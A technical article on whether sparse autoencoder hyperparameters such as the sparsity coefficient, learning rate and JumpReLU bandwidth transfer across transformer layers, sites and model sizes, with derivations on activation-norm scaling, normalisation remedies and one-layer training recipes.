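# Transfer of sparse autoencoder hyperparameters across layers, sites and model sizes

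## Sparse autoencoders, their training settings and what transfer means

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that reconstructs the internal activations of a larger network, usually a language model, using only a few active units at a time. Interpretability researchers, who study how neural networks arrive at their outputs, turned to SAEs because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. One possible explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction and using only a few directions at once. Researchers use SAEs to try to recover those directions.

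Training an SAE requires choosing several numbers beforehand, called hyperparameters or settings. Searching for good values separately at every point of a large model takes a lot of compute. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released more than 2,000 SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models in *Gemma Scope*, a project that took over a fifth of the compute used to train GPT-3. Tuning the settings in one place and reusing them elsewhere takes less compute. A setting transfers if it also works in the new place, so whether it transfers depends largely on how "works" is defined.

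### The three sites in a transformer layer

A transformer, the architecture behind most language models, splits text into tokens and keeps a running vector for each one, the residual stream. Every layer adds to this vector twice. First an attention sublayer brings in information from other tokens, then an MLP (multilayer perceptron) sublayer processes each token by itself. If $h$ is the vector that enters the layer, and we leave out the normalisation steps,

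$$h_{\text{mid}} = h + \text{Attention}(h), \qquad h_{\text{out}} = h_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(h_{\text{mid}}).$$

The three sites where an SAE can read activations are the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream $h_{\text{out}}$. The exact reading point varies slightly between projects. Lieberum and colleagues take the attention heads' outputs before the sublayer's last linear map, and the MLP output after a normalisation step. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers, so it has 78 combinations of layer and site, each with its own SAE. The residual stream carries everything that earlier layers have written, whereas one sublayer's output is typically a small fraction of it. The activation norm, which is the length of the vector, also differs widely between layers and sites, and the next section covers how this affects a fixed setting.

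### Encoder, decoder and loss

Given an activation $x$ with $n$ entries, an SAE with $M$ latents computes

$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}f + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The encoder first computes an activation for each latent, using a function $\sigma$ that sets many of them to zero. In the simplest SAEs, $\sigma$ is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Two later variants are TopK, which keeps only the largest activations, and JumpReLU, which keeps only those above a learned threshold. The decoder then multiplies each latent's direction, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, by the latent's activation and adds up the results. The width $M$ is usually much larger than $n$.

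Training minimises a sum of two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\, S(f).$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. $S$ is a sparsity penalty, and the sparsity coefficient $\lambda$ is its weight. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) used the L1 penalty, the sum of the latent activations. JumpReLU SAEs such as those in Gemma Scope penalise the number of active latents directly.

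A toy autoencoder with two input dimensions and three latents shows how the loss is calculated. Its decoder directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6). The encoder uses the same directions with a bias of −1.5 on each latent, and the decoder has no bias. For $x = (3, 1)$, the dot products are 3, 1 and 3. Adding the bias gives 1.5, −0.5 and 1.5, and ReLU sets the negative value to zero, leaving two active latents. The decoder returns 1.5 × (1, 0) + 1.5 × (0.8, 0.6) = (2.7, 0.9), with a squared error of 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.10. The L1 norm of the activations is 3, so at $\lambda = 0.1$ the loss is 0.10 + 0.30 = 0.40.

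The reconstruction has the right direction but is 10% too short. Trained SAEs have the same fault, which Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) call shrinkage in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*. They trace it to the L1 penalty. Because lowering an activation always lowers the penalty, training settles on activations somewhat below the accurate values. Doubling the length of every decoder direction and halving every latent activation also lowers the penalty, from 3 to 1.5, without changing $\hat{x}$. To prevent this, Rajamanoharan and colleagues fix the length of each decoder direction at one.

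If the penalty in the toy case counts active latents, the two-latent code above has a loss of $0.10 + 2\lambda$. The best code with a single latent leaves a squared error of 1.0, so its loss is $1.0 + \lambda$, which is lower once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.9. An extra active latent therefore lowers the loss only if it reduces the squared error by more than $\lambda$.

### The settings and what they do

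Gemma Scope is a convenient reference point because it covers every layer and site of two models with mostly constant settings.

| Setting | What it controls | Value in Gemma Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Sparsity coefficient λ | Weight of the sparsity penalty | Several values at each place |
| Learning rate | Size of each training step | 7 × 10⁻⁵ throughout |
| Learning-rate warmup | Smaller steps at the start | From a tenth to the full rate over 1,000 steps |
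| Sparsity warmup | Weaker penalty at the start | From 0 to λ over 10,000 steps |
| Width | Number of latents | About 16,000 to 1 million |
| Training tokens | Amount of activation data | 4 to 16 billion, more for the widest SAEs |
| Bandwidth ε (JumpReLU only) | How training estimates gradients for the thresholds | 0.001 throughout |

Values of $\lambda$ from different projects are not comparable because codebases scale the loss differently and use different penalties. Rajamanoharan and colleagues, for instance, divide the squared error by the number of dimensions. Cunningham and colleagues used a $\lambda$ of 0.00086 for their main comparison, while *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) lists 5.0.

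Sparsity warmup delays the full sparsity penalty because applying it before the SAE has learned anything can produce dead latents, which stop activating and so contribute nothing. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) adds penalties to TopK SAEs, but only after the first 10 of 50 passes through the data, so that the SAE can first settle into a useful reconstruction. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method with a separate penalty weight for each latent. To keep latents from dying early, the method holds these weights equal for 4,000 steps and gives them full effect only 2,000 steps later. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) found that up to 90% of latents were dead when they took no countermeasures.

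A JumpReLU threshold acts as a switch, so it has no useful gradient. Training instead estimates the gradient from activations near the threshold, and the bandwidth sets how near they must be. According to Lieberum and colleagues, a large bandwidth makes this estimate steady but biased, and the SAE ends up sparse with a worse reconstruction than it could have achieved. With a very small bandwidth, the estimate is so noisy that the thresholds fail to train and the SAE never becomes sparse.

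### Measuring the result

L0 is the average number of latents active on a token; in the toy case it is 2. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) measures reconstruction:

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\bar{x}\|^2},$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the mean activation. An FVU of 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than always predicting the mean. Because of the division, one can set FVUs from different layers side by side, though with some care. In many models a few enormous activation values put most of the variance along one direction, the first principal component. An SAE that rebuilds this direction well gets a low FVU whatever it does with the rest. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on Qwen-2.5-7B that explained 99.96% of the variance and still missed 33% of the variance outside that direction. If the direction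 holds a share $w_1$ of the variance, the FVU on everything else is roughly the reported figure divided by $1-w_1$. That share changes with depth (in Pythia-1.4B it is much lower at the final layer than in the middle), so equal FVUs at two layers can hide quite different errors.

Delta loss is the increase in the language model's prediction loss when $\hat{x}$ replaces $x$ as the model runs. In Gemma Scope's middle layers, FVU is about the same at all three sites, but delta loss is consistently higher on the residual stream. Lieberum and colleagues conjecture that a small error in the residual stream corrupts the input to every later layer, while a large error in one sublayer's output is still a small error in the residual stream, to which that output is added.

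Many papers instead report "loss recovered", a scale on which 0% is the model's loss when zeros replace the activation and 100% is its loss when the activation is untouched. This scale can mislead when comparing sites. Zeroing the residual stream raises the loss so much that nearly any reconstruction scores well. At layer 13 of Gemma-7B, with the same $\lambda$ and learning rate, one of Rajamanoharan and colleagues' residual-stream SAEs recovers 97.6% of the loss but raises the model's loss by 0.66, while an MLP SAE recovers only 71.3% but raises it by 0.013. The largest SAE that Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-4 recovers 98.2%, but with it in place GPT-4 predicts text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

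Fewer active latents generally mean a worse reconstruction, so researchers train several SAEs with different $\lambda$ and plot fidelity against L0 to get a sparsity-fidelity curve. One SAE is better than another if it is both sparser and more faithful. Cunningham and colleagues found that the curve was smooth, with no "knee" that would single out one value of $\lambda$.

A better curve still does not prove that an SAE has found the model's own concepts. Gao and colleagues describe the extreme case of an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per token, which could reconstruct every activation perfectly by having a latent for each but would explain nothing. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, show the problem at ordinary sizes. They built artificial activations from 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average, and trained an SAE with an L0 of only 5. It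 reached a squared error of 2.73 by blending correlated features into single latents. An SAE with exactly the right features, held to the same L0, had an error of 4.88, so it would look worse on the curve. For real models, Delisle and Tan cite the SAEBench benchmark, where better curves did not reliably bring better concept detection or more interpretable latents. Lieberum and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the field had no consensus on a reliable quality measure, and these later results give little reason to think a single measure is enough.

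### Three senses of transfer

In the strictest sense, transfer means that the same hyperparameter value gives the same L0 everywhere. $\lambda$ did not transfer in this sense across the ordinary L1-trained SAEs that Rajamanoharan and colleagues fitted to Gemma-7B's MLP outputs. With $\lambda$ at 3 × 10⁻⁵, a learning rate of 0.00075 and equal width, L0 was 15.3 at layer 6, 80.8 at layer 13 and 56.8 at layer 20. Chance probably accounts for little of this variation, because two MLP runs at layer 20 with the same listed settings as each other, and a slightly lower $\lambda$ than above, gave 68.1 and 75.6. The value transferred much better on attention outputs, where L0 was 54.6, 68.8 and 50.3 at the same three layers.

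In a second sense, a value transfers if it is near the best available at the new place. In the MLP runs at layers 13 and 20, the L0 values disagree, so the coefficient does not transfer in the first sense. It does transfer in the second sense among ordinary SAEs, because no other ordinary SAE in the authors' tables for either layer is both sparser and more faithful. At layer 6 it transfers in neither sense. A run there with $\lambda$ more than twice as high had a lower L0 (12.0) and recovered more of the loss (75% against 64%), although a heavier penalty normally reduces the loss recovered. The likely reason is dead latents, since only 15% of the latents were alive in the run with the lower $\lambda$, compared with 95% in the other.

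Each value of $\lambda$ picks a different point on the curve, so the best value depends on the target. If Chanin and Garriga-Alonso are right that every place has its own correct L0, then forcing the same L0 on all layers could be a mistake. Settings such as the learning rate and the bandwidth are easier to judge, because we can check whether they shift the whole curve. Lieberum and colleagues swept the bandwidth at several layers and sites and found that 0.001 gave a good trade-off on inputs rescaled to a common size. They used that value everywhere, but still trained with several values of $\lambda$ at each place.

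In the weakest sense, a value transfers if the SAE trains without collapse. Cunningham and colleagues' pipeline worked on the residual stream, but on MLP layers after the first few it left so many latents dead that a dictionary with twice as many latents as neurons might have fewer than half of its latents active enough to interpret. L0 alone may not reveal such a failure. With $\lambda$ at 10⁻⁵ and a learning rate of 0.001, the Gemma-7B residual-stream SAEs had unremarkable L0 values of 19.0 at layer 6 and 27.6 at layer 27. However, the layer 6 SAE recovered 91% of the loss, while the layer 27 SAE recovered 47% and had only 1.7% of its latents alive. I would not attribute the failure at layer 27 to $\lambda$ alone.

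None of the six ordinary SAEs listed for layer 27, with $\lambda$ from 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.2 × 10⁻⁵, recovered more than 62%. The paper's Gated SAE, which determines whether a latent is active separately from estimating its size, reached 90% at that layer with different settings.

All three senses concern settings, but the literature also uses "transfer" for reusing trained weights. In *Accelerating Sparse Autoencoder Training via Layer-Wise Transfer Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues (2024) initialized SAEs for Pythia-160M with the weights of an adjacent layer's SAE. These SAEs matched or beat those trained from scratch, with as little as a tenth of the training tokens. The hyperparameters were fixed throughout, and the paper lists not exploring $\lambda$ and width among its limitations, so the result doesn't show whether those settings suited every layer.

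### Why it matters

If a setting suits one layer better than another, a difference between the two layers' SAEs may reflect the setting and not the model. Cunningham and colleagues used one coefficient and one relative width for all residual-stream layers in their main comparison, and found that the SAE's advantage in interpretability over older methods shrank with depth until it nearly vanished at the last layer. They suggest that SAEs, or automatic interpretation, may work less well in later layers. A coefficient that fits early layers better would produce a similar pattern, and ruling this out would require comparing the layers at more than one value.

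The same caution applies to claims about the models themselves. *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models* (2023) reports that in four BERT models sparsity falls after the embedding layer and rises again towards the end. Reading this as a fact about BERT assumes that the sparse coding method fitted each layer about equally well. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which studies a related method that also makes the computation between two SAEs sparse, speculates that better performance would require tuning each layer individually. Shared settings are still in use, for example in *Multilingual Steering by Design*, which gives a single list of settings, including coefficient, bandwidth, learning rate and width, for SAEs at multiple layers.

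## How activation size changes the effect of a fixed setting

If every activation vector doubles in length and an SAE reconstructs them equally well, the squared error quadruples, while the L1 penalty only doubles and the number of active latents stays the same. The same λ therefore balances error against sparsity differently at a layer with longer activations. Lieberum and colleagues report that raw activation norms vary over multiple orders of magnitude between layers and sites, and *Normalizing Sparse Autoencoders*, a forum post, shows that norms differ by layer in GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Gemma.

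### Multiplying the activations by α

Suppose that the activations at one layer are exactly those at another, multiplied by α. Real layers differ in other ways too, but this case isolates the effect of size. Take any ReLU SAE for the original activations, keep its weight matrices and multiply both of its biases by α. Since ReLU(αz) = α ReLU(z) for positive α, every latent activation and every reconstruction also grows by α:

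$$f \to \alpha f, \qquad \hat{x} \to \alpha \hat{x}.$$

The same latents are active on every token, so L0 and FVU do not change. A coefficient that transferred perfectly would lead training to this rescaled SAE. With squared error and an L1 penalty, however, its loss is

$$\alpha^2\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\alpha\|f\|_1 = \alpha^2\left(\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \frac{\lambda}{\alpha}\|f\|_1\right).$$

The factor α² multiplies the loss of every candidate SAE equally, so it doesn't affect which one is best. The expression in brackets is the original loss with λ/α in place of λ. Longer activations therefore weaken the penalty, so one has to multiply λ by α to get the same SAE back.

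In the toy autoencoder of the previous section, the squared error was 0.10 and the penalty 0.30 at λ = 0.1, so the penalty made up 75% of the loss. With activations ten times longer, the error becomes 10 and the penalty 3, so the penalty's share falls to 23%. Raising λ to 1 brings it back to 75%.

A penalty on the number of active latents does not grow at all, so the mismatch is greater:

$$\alpha^2\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\|f\|_0 = \alpha^2\left(\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \frac{\lambda}{\alpha^2}\|f\|_0\right).$$

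Activations ten times longer now weaken the penalty a hundredfold. (A JumpReLU SAE also needs its thresholds multiplied by α for this argument to hold.)

Some codebases divide the squared error by the variance of the activations or by their mean squared norm. Call this divisor V. It grows by α², so the error term stays the same while the L1 term still grows:

$$\frac{\alpha^2\|x-\hat{x}\|^2}{\alpha^2 V} + \lambda\alpha\|f\|_1 = \frac{\|x-\hat{x}\|^2}{V} + (\lambda\alpha)\|f\|_1.$$

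The effect has changed direction, and longer activations now make the SAE sparser. If the error is not squared, both terms grow by α and the balance holds:

$$\alpha\|x-\hat{x}\| + \lambda\alpha\|f\|_1 = \alpha\left(\|x-\hat{x}\| + \lambda\|f\|_1\right).$$

| Error term | Penalty | Effective coefficient | L0 at a fixed λ as activations grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | L1 | λ/α | Rises |
| Squared | L0 | λ/α² | Rises |
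| Squared, divided by variance or mean squared norm | L1 | λα | Falls |
| Squared, divided by variance or mean squared norm | L0 | λ | Unchanged |
| Squared, divided by mean norm | L1 | λ | Unchanged |
| Unsquared | L1 | λ | Unchanged |

In the Gated SAE paper, Rajamanoharan and colleagues divided by the mean norm for their ordinary SAEs on Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B, with the stated aim of improving hyperparameter transfer. If they divided by the norm, as printed, and not by its square, activation size should not affect λ in those runs. Something else would then have to explain why one coefficient gave very different L0 values across three MLP layers.

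### The case of a single latent

With one latent the minimum is easy to find. Let a be the amount of a feature present in the activation and f the latent's activation, which cannot be negative. Training minimises

$$(a-f)^2 + \lambda f.$$

The derivative with respect to f is −2(a − f) + λ, which is zero at f = a − λ/2. If a is below λ/2 this value would be negative, so the best choice is f = 0. The penalty thus takes a constant amount from every feature, however strong. At λ = 1 the amount is 0.5:

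| True strength a | Learned activation f | Loss of strength |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5 | 5% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.4 | 0 | 100% |

If these activations all became ten times longer, the weakest feature would have strength 4 and the SAE would learn a strength of 3.5 for it. With the same λ, a feature can therefore disappear at one layer and survive at another, even though it makes up the same share of the activation at both.

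With an L0 penalty, as in the toy autoencoder, activating a latent lowers the loss only if it reduces the squared error by more than λ. The latent can take the accurate value f = a, which reduces the error by a², so a must exceed √λ. At λ = 1, the feature of strength 10 is kept without shrinkage, the one of strength 0.4 is dropped, and for a feature of strength 1 the loss is the same either way.

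Wright and Sharkey (2024), in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, derived the L1 result and compared it with SAEs on all six layers of Pythia-70m. They removed the sparsity penalty, retrained only the decoder and a scaling factor for each latent, and measured how much each latent's contribution grew back. Under the formula, this growth should not depend on the latent's strength or on how often it is active. At layer 5, the growth had a correlation of only −0.08 with log strength but 0.57 with log frequency. The formula seems roughly right about size but seems to miss an effect of frequency, perhaps because real latents interfere with one another.

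### Averaging, summing and the square root

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, discussed several of these losses in an online comment after he and another SAE developer found that their error figures disagreed. The other developer's code divided the squared error by the variance within each batch but left the L1 term alone. Marks pointed out that scaling the activations by α would then scale only the penalty. If activations grow with depth, later layers therefore get a heavier penalty. He preferred the unsquared error, which the dictionary_learning codebase used, because it keeps the balance between error and penalty when activations are scaled.

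The unsquared loss changes more than the scaling, however. With a single latent it becomes |a − f| + λf, which is lowest at f = a whenever λ is below 1 and at f = 0 whenever λ is above 1, regardless of a. Suppose instead that the other latents leave an error of length e at right angles to this one. For λ below 1 and a strong enough feature, the minimum is then at

$$f = a - \frac{\lambda e}{\sqrt{1-\lambda^2}}.$$

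Shrinkage is proportional to the remaining error, which grows with α like everything else, so the balance holds. This proportionality also means that a token the SAE reconstructs poorly loses more from each latent than one it reconstructs well, which doesn't happen with squared error.

Marks also noticed that both codebases averaged the squared error over the dimensions of the activation when they should have summed it. For n dimensions,

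$$\frac{1}{n}\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\|f\|_1 = \frac{1}{n}\left(\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + n\lambda\|f\|_1\right),$$

so a coefficient for the averaged loss is worth n times as much as the same number in the summed loss. The factor was 768 for the other developer's model and 512 for his. A λ of 0.001 in the averaged loss corresponds to 0.768 and 0.512 respectively, and moving it from the smaller model to the larger one makes the penalty 1.5 times heavier before any difference in the activations comes into play. If the average is taken inside a square root, the factor is √n, or about 23 for 512 dimensions.

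Wright and Sharkey's loss also uses this average. With 512 dimensions, their coefficient of 0.002 is equivalent to 1.02 in the summed form, close to the λ = 1 of the example above. Under the one-latent formula, each feature would lose 0.51 units of strength.

### Whether the learning rate has to change

Marks added that the unsquared loss might require scaling the learning rate by 1/α. This is correct for the weight matrices under plain gradient descent, because each step is the learning rate times the gradient, and a loss α times larger has gradients α times larger.

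Most of the SAEs discussed here use Adam, an optimiser that divides each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, show that a constant factor c then cancels. If $\hat{m}$ is the running average of the gradient, $\hat{v}$ that of its square and η the learning rate, the step is

$$\eta\,\frac{c\,\hat{m}}{\sqrt{c^2\,\hat{v}}} = \eta\,\frac{\hat{m}}{\sqrt{\hat{v}}}.$$

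The cancellation is not quite exact because Adam adds a small constant, usually 10⁻⁸, to the denominator, but this matters only when gradients are about that small. Gradient clipping is more likely to cause trouble. The recipe in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) shortens any gradient longer than 1 before the Adam update. Multiplying the loss by 100 could push most gradients over that limit, and batches with unusually large gradients would then lose their extra influence.

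So Marks's correction is largely unnecessary with Adam, at least for the weights. The biases would need the opposite correction, a higher learning rate on longer activations. The rescaled SAE has the same weights as the original but biases α times larger, while Adam's steps are approximately bounded by the learning rate regardless of input size. At Gemma Scope's learning rate of 7 × 10⁻⁵, a bias entry that has to reach 0.07 needs about 1,000 full-size steps. If the activations were a hundred times longer, it would have to reach 7, which would take about 100,000 steps, or roughly a tenth of a run on 4 billion tokens.

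A little experimental evidence suggests that results are not very sensitive to the learning rate. When Rajamanoharan and colleagues introduced their division by the norm, they changed the learning rate from 0.0003, which they had tuned on a one-layer model, to 0.001 and 0.00075. They noticed no difference in the sparsity-fidelity curve and did not tune the learning rate further. This check was informal, but the result fits what Adam's update rule implies.

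### Thresholds and bandwidth

JumpReLU SAEs add two quantities that have the same units as the activations, the threshold θ of each latent and the bandwidth ε. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, derive how the expected loss changes with the threshold:

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]}{\partial\theta} = \left(\mathbb{E}[I \mid z=\theta] - \lambda\right)p(\theta).$$

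Here z is the latent's value before the threshold applies, p(θ) is the probability density of z at θ, and I is the reduction in squared error from activating the latent when z = θ. For a latent on its own, I is θ², so the derivative is zero when θ² = λ. This agrees with the rule that a² must exceed λ. A fixed λ therefore puts the threshold at √λ whether typical activations are 0.1 or 100.

Training estimates this derivative from a batch of N tokens by summing I − λ over the tokens whose z lies within ε/2 of the threshold and dividing by Nε. Multiplying the activations by α spreads z over a range α times wider, so a window of fixed width around the rescaled threshold contains about 1/α as many tokens. With α = 10, the estimate is noisier because it uses about a tenth as many tokens. With α = 0.1, the window is ten times wider relative to the spread of z, and the estimate is biased by tokens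 that are relatively far from the threshold. To keep the same trade-off between noise and bias, both ε and the initial threshold have to scale in proportion to α.

Bandwidths from different projects therefore need to be converted to the same units before they are compared. *Jumping Ahead* uses 0.001 for inputs with a mean squared norm of 1. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) recommends 2 for inputs with a mean norm of √n. With n = 4,096, this is 2/64, or about 0.03 in the units of *Jumping Ahead*, so the two values differ by a factor of about 30 rather than 2,000. The remaining difference is presumably due to the methods. Anthropic uses the estimated gradient to train all the SAE's parameters, not only the thresholds, and replaces the count of active latents with a smooth function, tanh(4f) for a latent with a decoder direction of length one. This function also depends on activation size.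 It is roughly proportional to f when f is well below 0.25 and levels off when f is well above it, so it would behave almost like a count on activations with much larger norms.

### Dividing the inputs by one number

All of these effects come from the absolute size of the activations, and one division removes them. Before training, compute

$$s = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|x\|^2}$$

over a sample of tokens from the layer and site in question, and train on x/s. If the activations grow by α, so does s, and the SAE receives the same inputs as before. The penalty, thresholds, bandwidth, biases and clipping limit then all work on the same scale everywhere.

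Lieberum and colleagues normalised activations this way throughout Gemma Scope, and say that it makes λ and ε in particular transfer more reliably. Rajamanoharan and colleagues write in *Jumping Ahead* that their default initial threshold and bandwidth carry over "quite reliably" once the data is normalised. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) normalises a protein language model's activations to an average norm of 1 for the same purpose.

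The division isn't needed after training, because multiplying the biases and thresholds by s, with the weights unchanged, gives an SAE that accepts raw activations and activates the same latents.

Anthropic scales activations to a mean norm of √n, where n is the number of dimensions, while Gemma Scope scales them to a mean squared norm of 1. Within a single model the choice hardly matters, since it only changes λ by a constant factor. Anthropic's suggested L1 coefficient of 5 would be 5/64, or about 0.08, on unit-norm inputs with 4,096 dimensions.

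### What one number cannot correct

Two activations can have the same norm but need different numbers of latents. Suppose one consists of a single feature of strength 1 and the other of 25 orthogonal features of strength 0.2, so that both have a norm of 1. An L1 coefficient of 0.1 shrinks each latent by 0.05. The single feature loses 5% of its strength and the 25 features lose 25% each, so the FVU (measured against zero) is 0.0025 for the first activation and 0.0625 for the second. An L0 penalty with any λ between 0.04 and 1 keeps the single feature and drops all 25 of the others.

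Anthropic's 2024 results show how much variation can remain after scaling. All of these SAEs have 131,072 latents and inputs scaled by the same rule:

| Site | L0 at λ = 2 | L0 at λ = 5 | L0 at λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer model, MLP | 99.6 | 38.7 | 20.1 |
| Four-layer model, MLP | 264.0 | 69.9 | 26.5 |
| Four-layer model, residual stream | 81.6 | 33.2 | 8.7 |

At λ = 5, L0 differs by a factor of two. A remaining difference in activation size would have the same effect as multiplying λ by a constant at one of the sites, but no constant makes the two MLP rows match. In the four-layer model, doubling λ from 5 to 10 reduces L0 from 70 to 26. In the one-layer model, interpolation suggests that the same drop requires multiplying λ by about 2.6. These are single runs, and Anthropic warns that L0 can be unstable. One change to training moved it by 30% while the squared error moved by less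 than 1%. Even so, the gap in L0 at λ = 2 is much larger than 30%.

*Normalizing Sparse Autoencoders* reports a similar result with a different design, which squashes latent activations into the range from 0 to 1 and rescales the loss by the layer's mean norm. The total activation of a layer's latents was no longer linked to the layer's input norm, but it still rose and then fell with depth. The post conjectures that activations in some layers are more "discrete" than in others.

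**Heavy-tailed norms.** Dividing all activations by one scalar sets only their average size, and a few very long vectors can dominate that average. If 99% of tokens have a norm of 1 and 1% have a norm of 100, the root mean square norm is about 10. After division, an ordinary token has a norm of about 0.1, so its effective sparsity coefficient is about 10 times higher than at a norm of 1 with an L1 penalty, and about 100 times higher with an L0 penalty. Dividing by the mean norm, which is about 2 here, raises the coefficient by factors of about 2 and 4 instead. Excluding the tokens with the largest norms also helps. Gemma Scope excludes start-of-text, end-of-text and padding tokens.

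Gao and colleagues go further and rescale each activation separately, after subtracting the mean of its entries, so that every input has a norm of 1. This removes the tail of the norm distribution, but it also discards the information in a vector's length. Errors on short vectors now count as much as errors on long ones. Fixed biases cannot undo the rescaling after training, because the divisor is different for each token.

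The same problem occurs within a single vector when a few directions dominate. If one direction holds 99% of the squared norm, the rest of a unit-norm vector has a length of only 0.1, and the penalty on everything outside that direction is again 10 or 100 times heavier than it appears. In Qwen-2.5-7B, a single direction held nearly 99.9% of the variance, judging by Delisle and Tan's figures from the previous section.

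One remedy is to scale each coordinate by its own standard deviation, as *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does for its residual-stream SAEs. This shrinks a dominant direction that lies along a single coordinate, but may not shrink one spread over many. It also changes what the SAE learns, because an error in a low-variance coordinate now counts as much as an error of the same relative size in a high-variance one.

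The two scaling conventions agree within a model but rest on different assumptions across models. Decode Research's *Training SAEs*, the guide to a widely used training library, scales activations by their average norm and sets an L1 coefficient of 5 in an example with 1,024 dimensions. If the mean norm there is √n, as in Anthropic's recipe, it equals 32, and a lone feature needs a strength above 2.5, or 7.8% of the norm, to stay active. With the same coefficient and 4,096 dimensions, the norm is 64 and the feature needs only 3.9%. Under Gemma Scope's convention, the minimum share is the same in both models. These calculations don't show whether a typical feature takes up a smaller share of the activation in a wider language model.

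### Predictions that data can test

If activation size is the main reason that λ fails to transfer, then SAEs trained on raw activations with squared error and an L1 penalty should have a higher L0 wherever the norm is larger. Plotting L0 against λ divided by the norm should make the curves from different layers line up. With an L0 penalty, the divisor should be the squared norm. SAEs trained with a codebase that divides the error by the variance but doesn't rescale the L1 penalty should show the opposite trend on the same model, so any test has to start from the exact loss. That includes tests on GPT-2 small, where researchers reused settings from one-layer models.

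Wright and Sharkey's Pythia-70m SAEs partly fit the first prediction. With the same coefficient at every layer, L0 rose from 13 at the first layer to 81 at the sixth, though not at every step. The reconstructions had between 84% and 89% of the original length at the first five layers, with no clear trend, and 99.5% at the last. If norms grew with depth, relative shrinkage should have declined steadily. One possible reason it didn't is that longer activations also bring in weak features that had been absent, and these shrink the most.

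The Gemma-7B tables in the Gated SAE paper allow a rough comparison between losses with and without division by the norm, because only the ordinary SAEs used it. From layer 6 to layer 20 of the residual stream, L0 rose by a factor of 2.7 to 2.9 for Gated SAEs at three coefficients where nearly all latents stayed alive. For ordinary SAEs at a learning rate of 0.00075 and coefficients from 10⁻⁵ to 3 × 10⁻⁵, it rose by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2. The division should make the rise smaller if norms grow between these layers, but these results support that only weakly, because most of the ordinary SAEs' latents were dead and the two architectures differ.

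A cleaner test would be to train the same SAE at many layers, with and without scalar normalisation. Normalisation should reduce the spread in L0 at a fixed λ, and any remaining spread should no longer follow the raw norm. With Adam, the best learning rate should change much less than the best λ does. With a fixed bandwidth on raw inputs, SAEs should never become sparse where activation norms are large, and should be sparse but reconstruct poorly where norms are small.

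## Settings tuned on one-layer models and reused across GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers and a 768-dimensional residual stream, offers an early test of these predictions. In early 2024, Joseph Bloom trained an SAE on the residual stream at every layer, with the same sparsity coefficient for each. Much of his procedure came from experiments on one-layer models, where trying many settings took little compute.

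### The one-layer recipes

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. They chose a small model partly because it probably contains fewer features, so smaller SAEs might cover all of them and the team could test settings quickly. The SAEs had between 512 and 131,072 latents and trained for 1 million steps on batches of 8,192 activation vectors, just over 8 billion in total. The loss averaged the squared error over the 512 dimensions but summed the latent activations, as in the two codebases that Marks compared.

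Two parts of this recipe spread widely. The first was starting the decoder bias at the geometric median of the activations, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. The second was "resampling" dead latents, which the team did at four points in the first 100,000 steps by giving each one new weights aimed at an input that the SAE was reconstructing badly. In a sweep of learning rates, lower values gave a lower loss and more features that appeared real, provided training lasted long enough.

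Bricken and colleagues chose these settings by judgement as much as by measurement. They looked for a single number to optimise but found none. An information-based score, for instance, could favour SAEs with an L0 in the hundreds. They relied instead on reading latents by hand, on reconstruction error and on how often each latent was active. They say they have no rigorous ablations because they adopted their modifications at different times and the modifications can interact.

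Arthur Conmy ran a more direct comparison on a one-layer model built by Neel Nanda, which uses GELU activations instead of ReLU. In *My best guess at the important tricks for training 1L SAEs*, he ranks five ingredients by their effect on L0 and loss recovered. Width comes first and resampling second. Replacing the targeted resampling with random reinitialisation lowered L0 slightly but greatly reduced loss recovered. Learning-rate warmup comes third, ahead of the learning rate itself, which is fourth. The warmup raises the rate from a tenth of its full value to the full value over 1,000 steps, at the start of training and after each resampling.

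The last setting is shuffling the activations so that each batch mixes many documents. The three SAEs that Conmy trained on unshuffled data were among his best, though he had expected training to get much worse without shuffling. Bricken and colleagues had considered this mixing important, and Conmy did not recommend dropping it on the basis of three runs.

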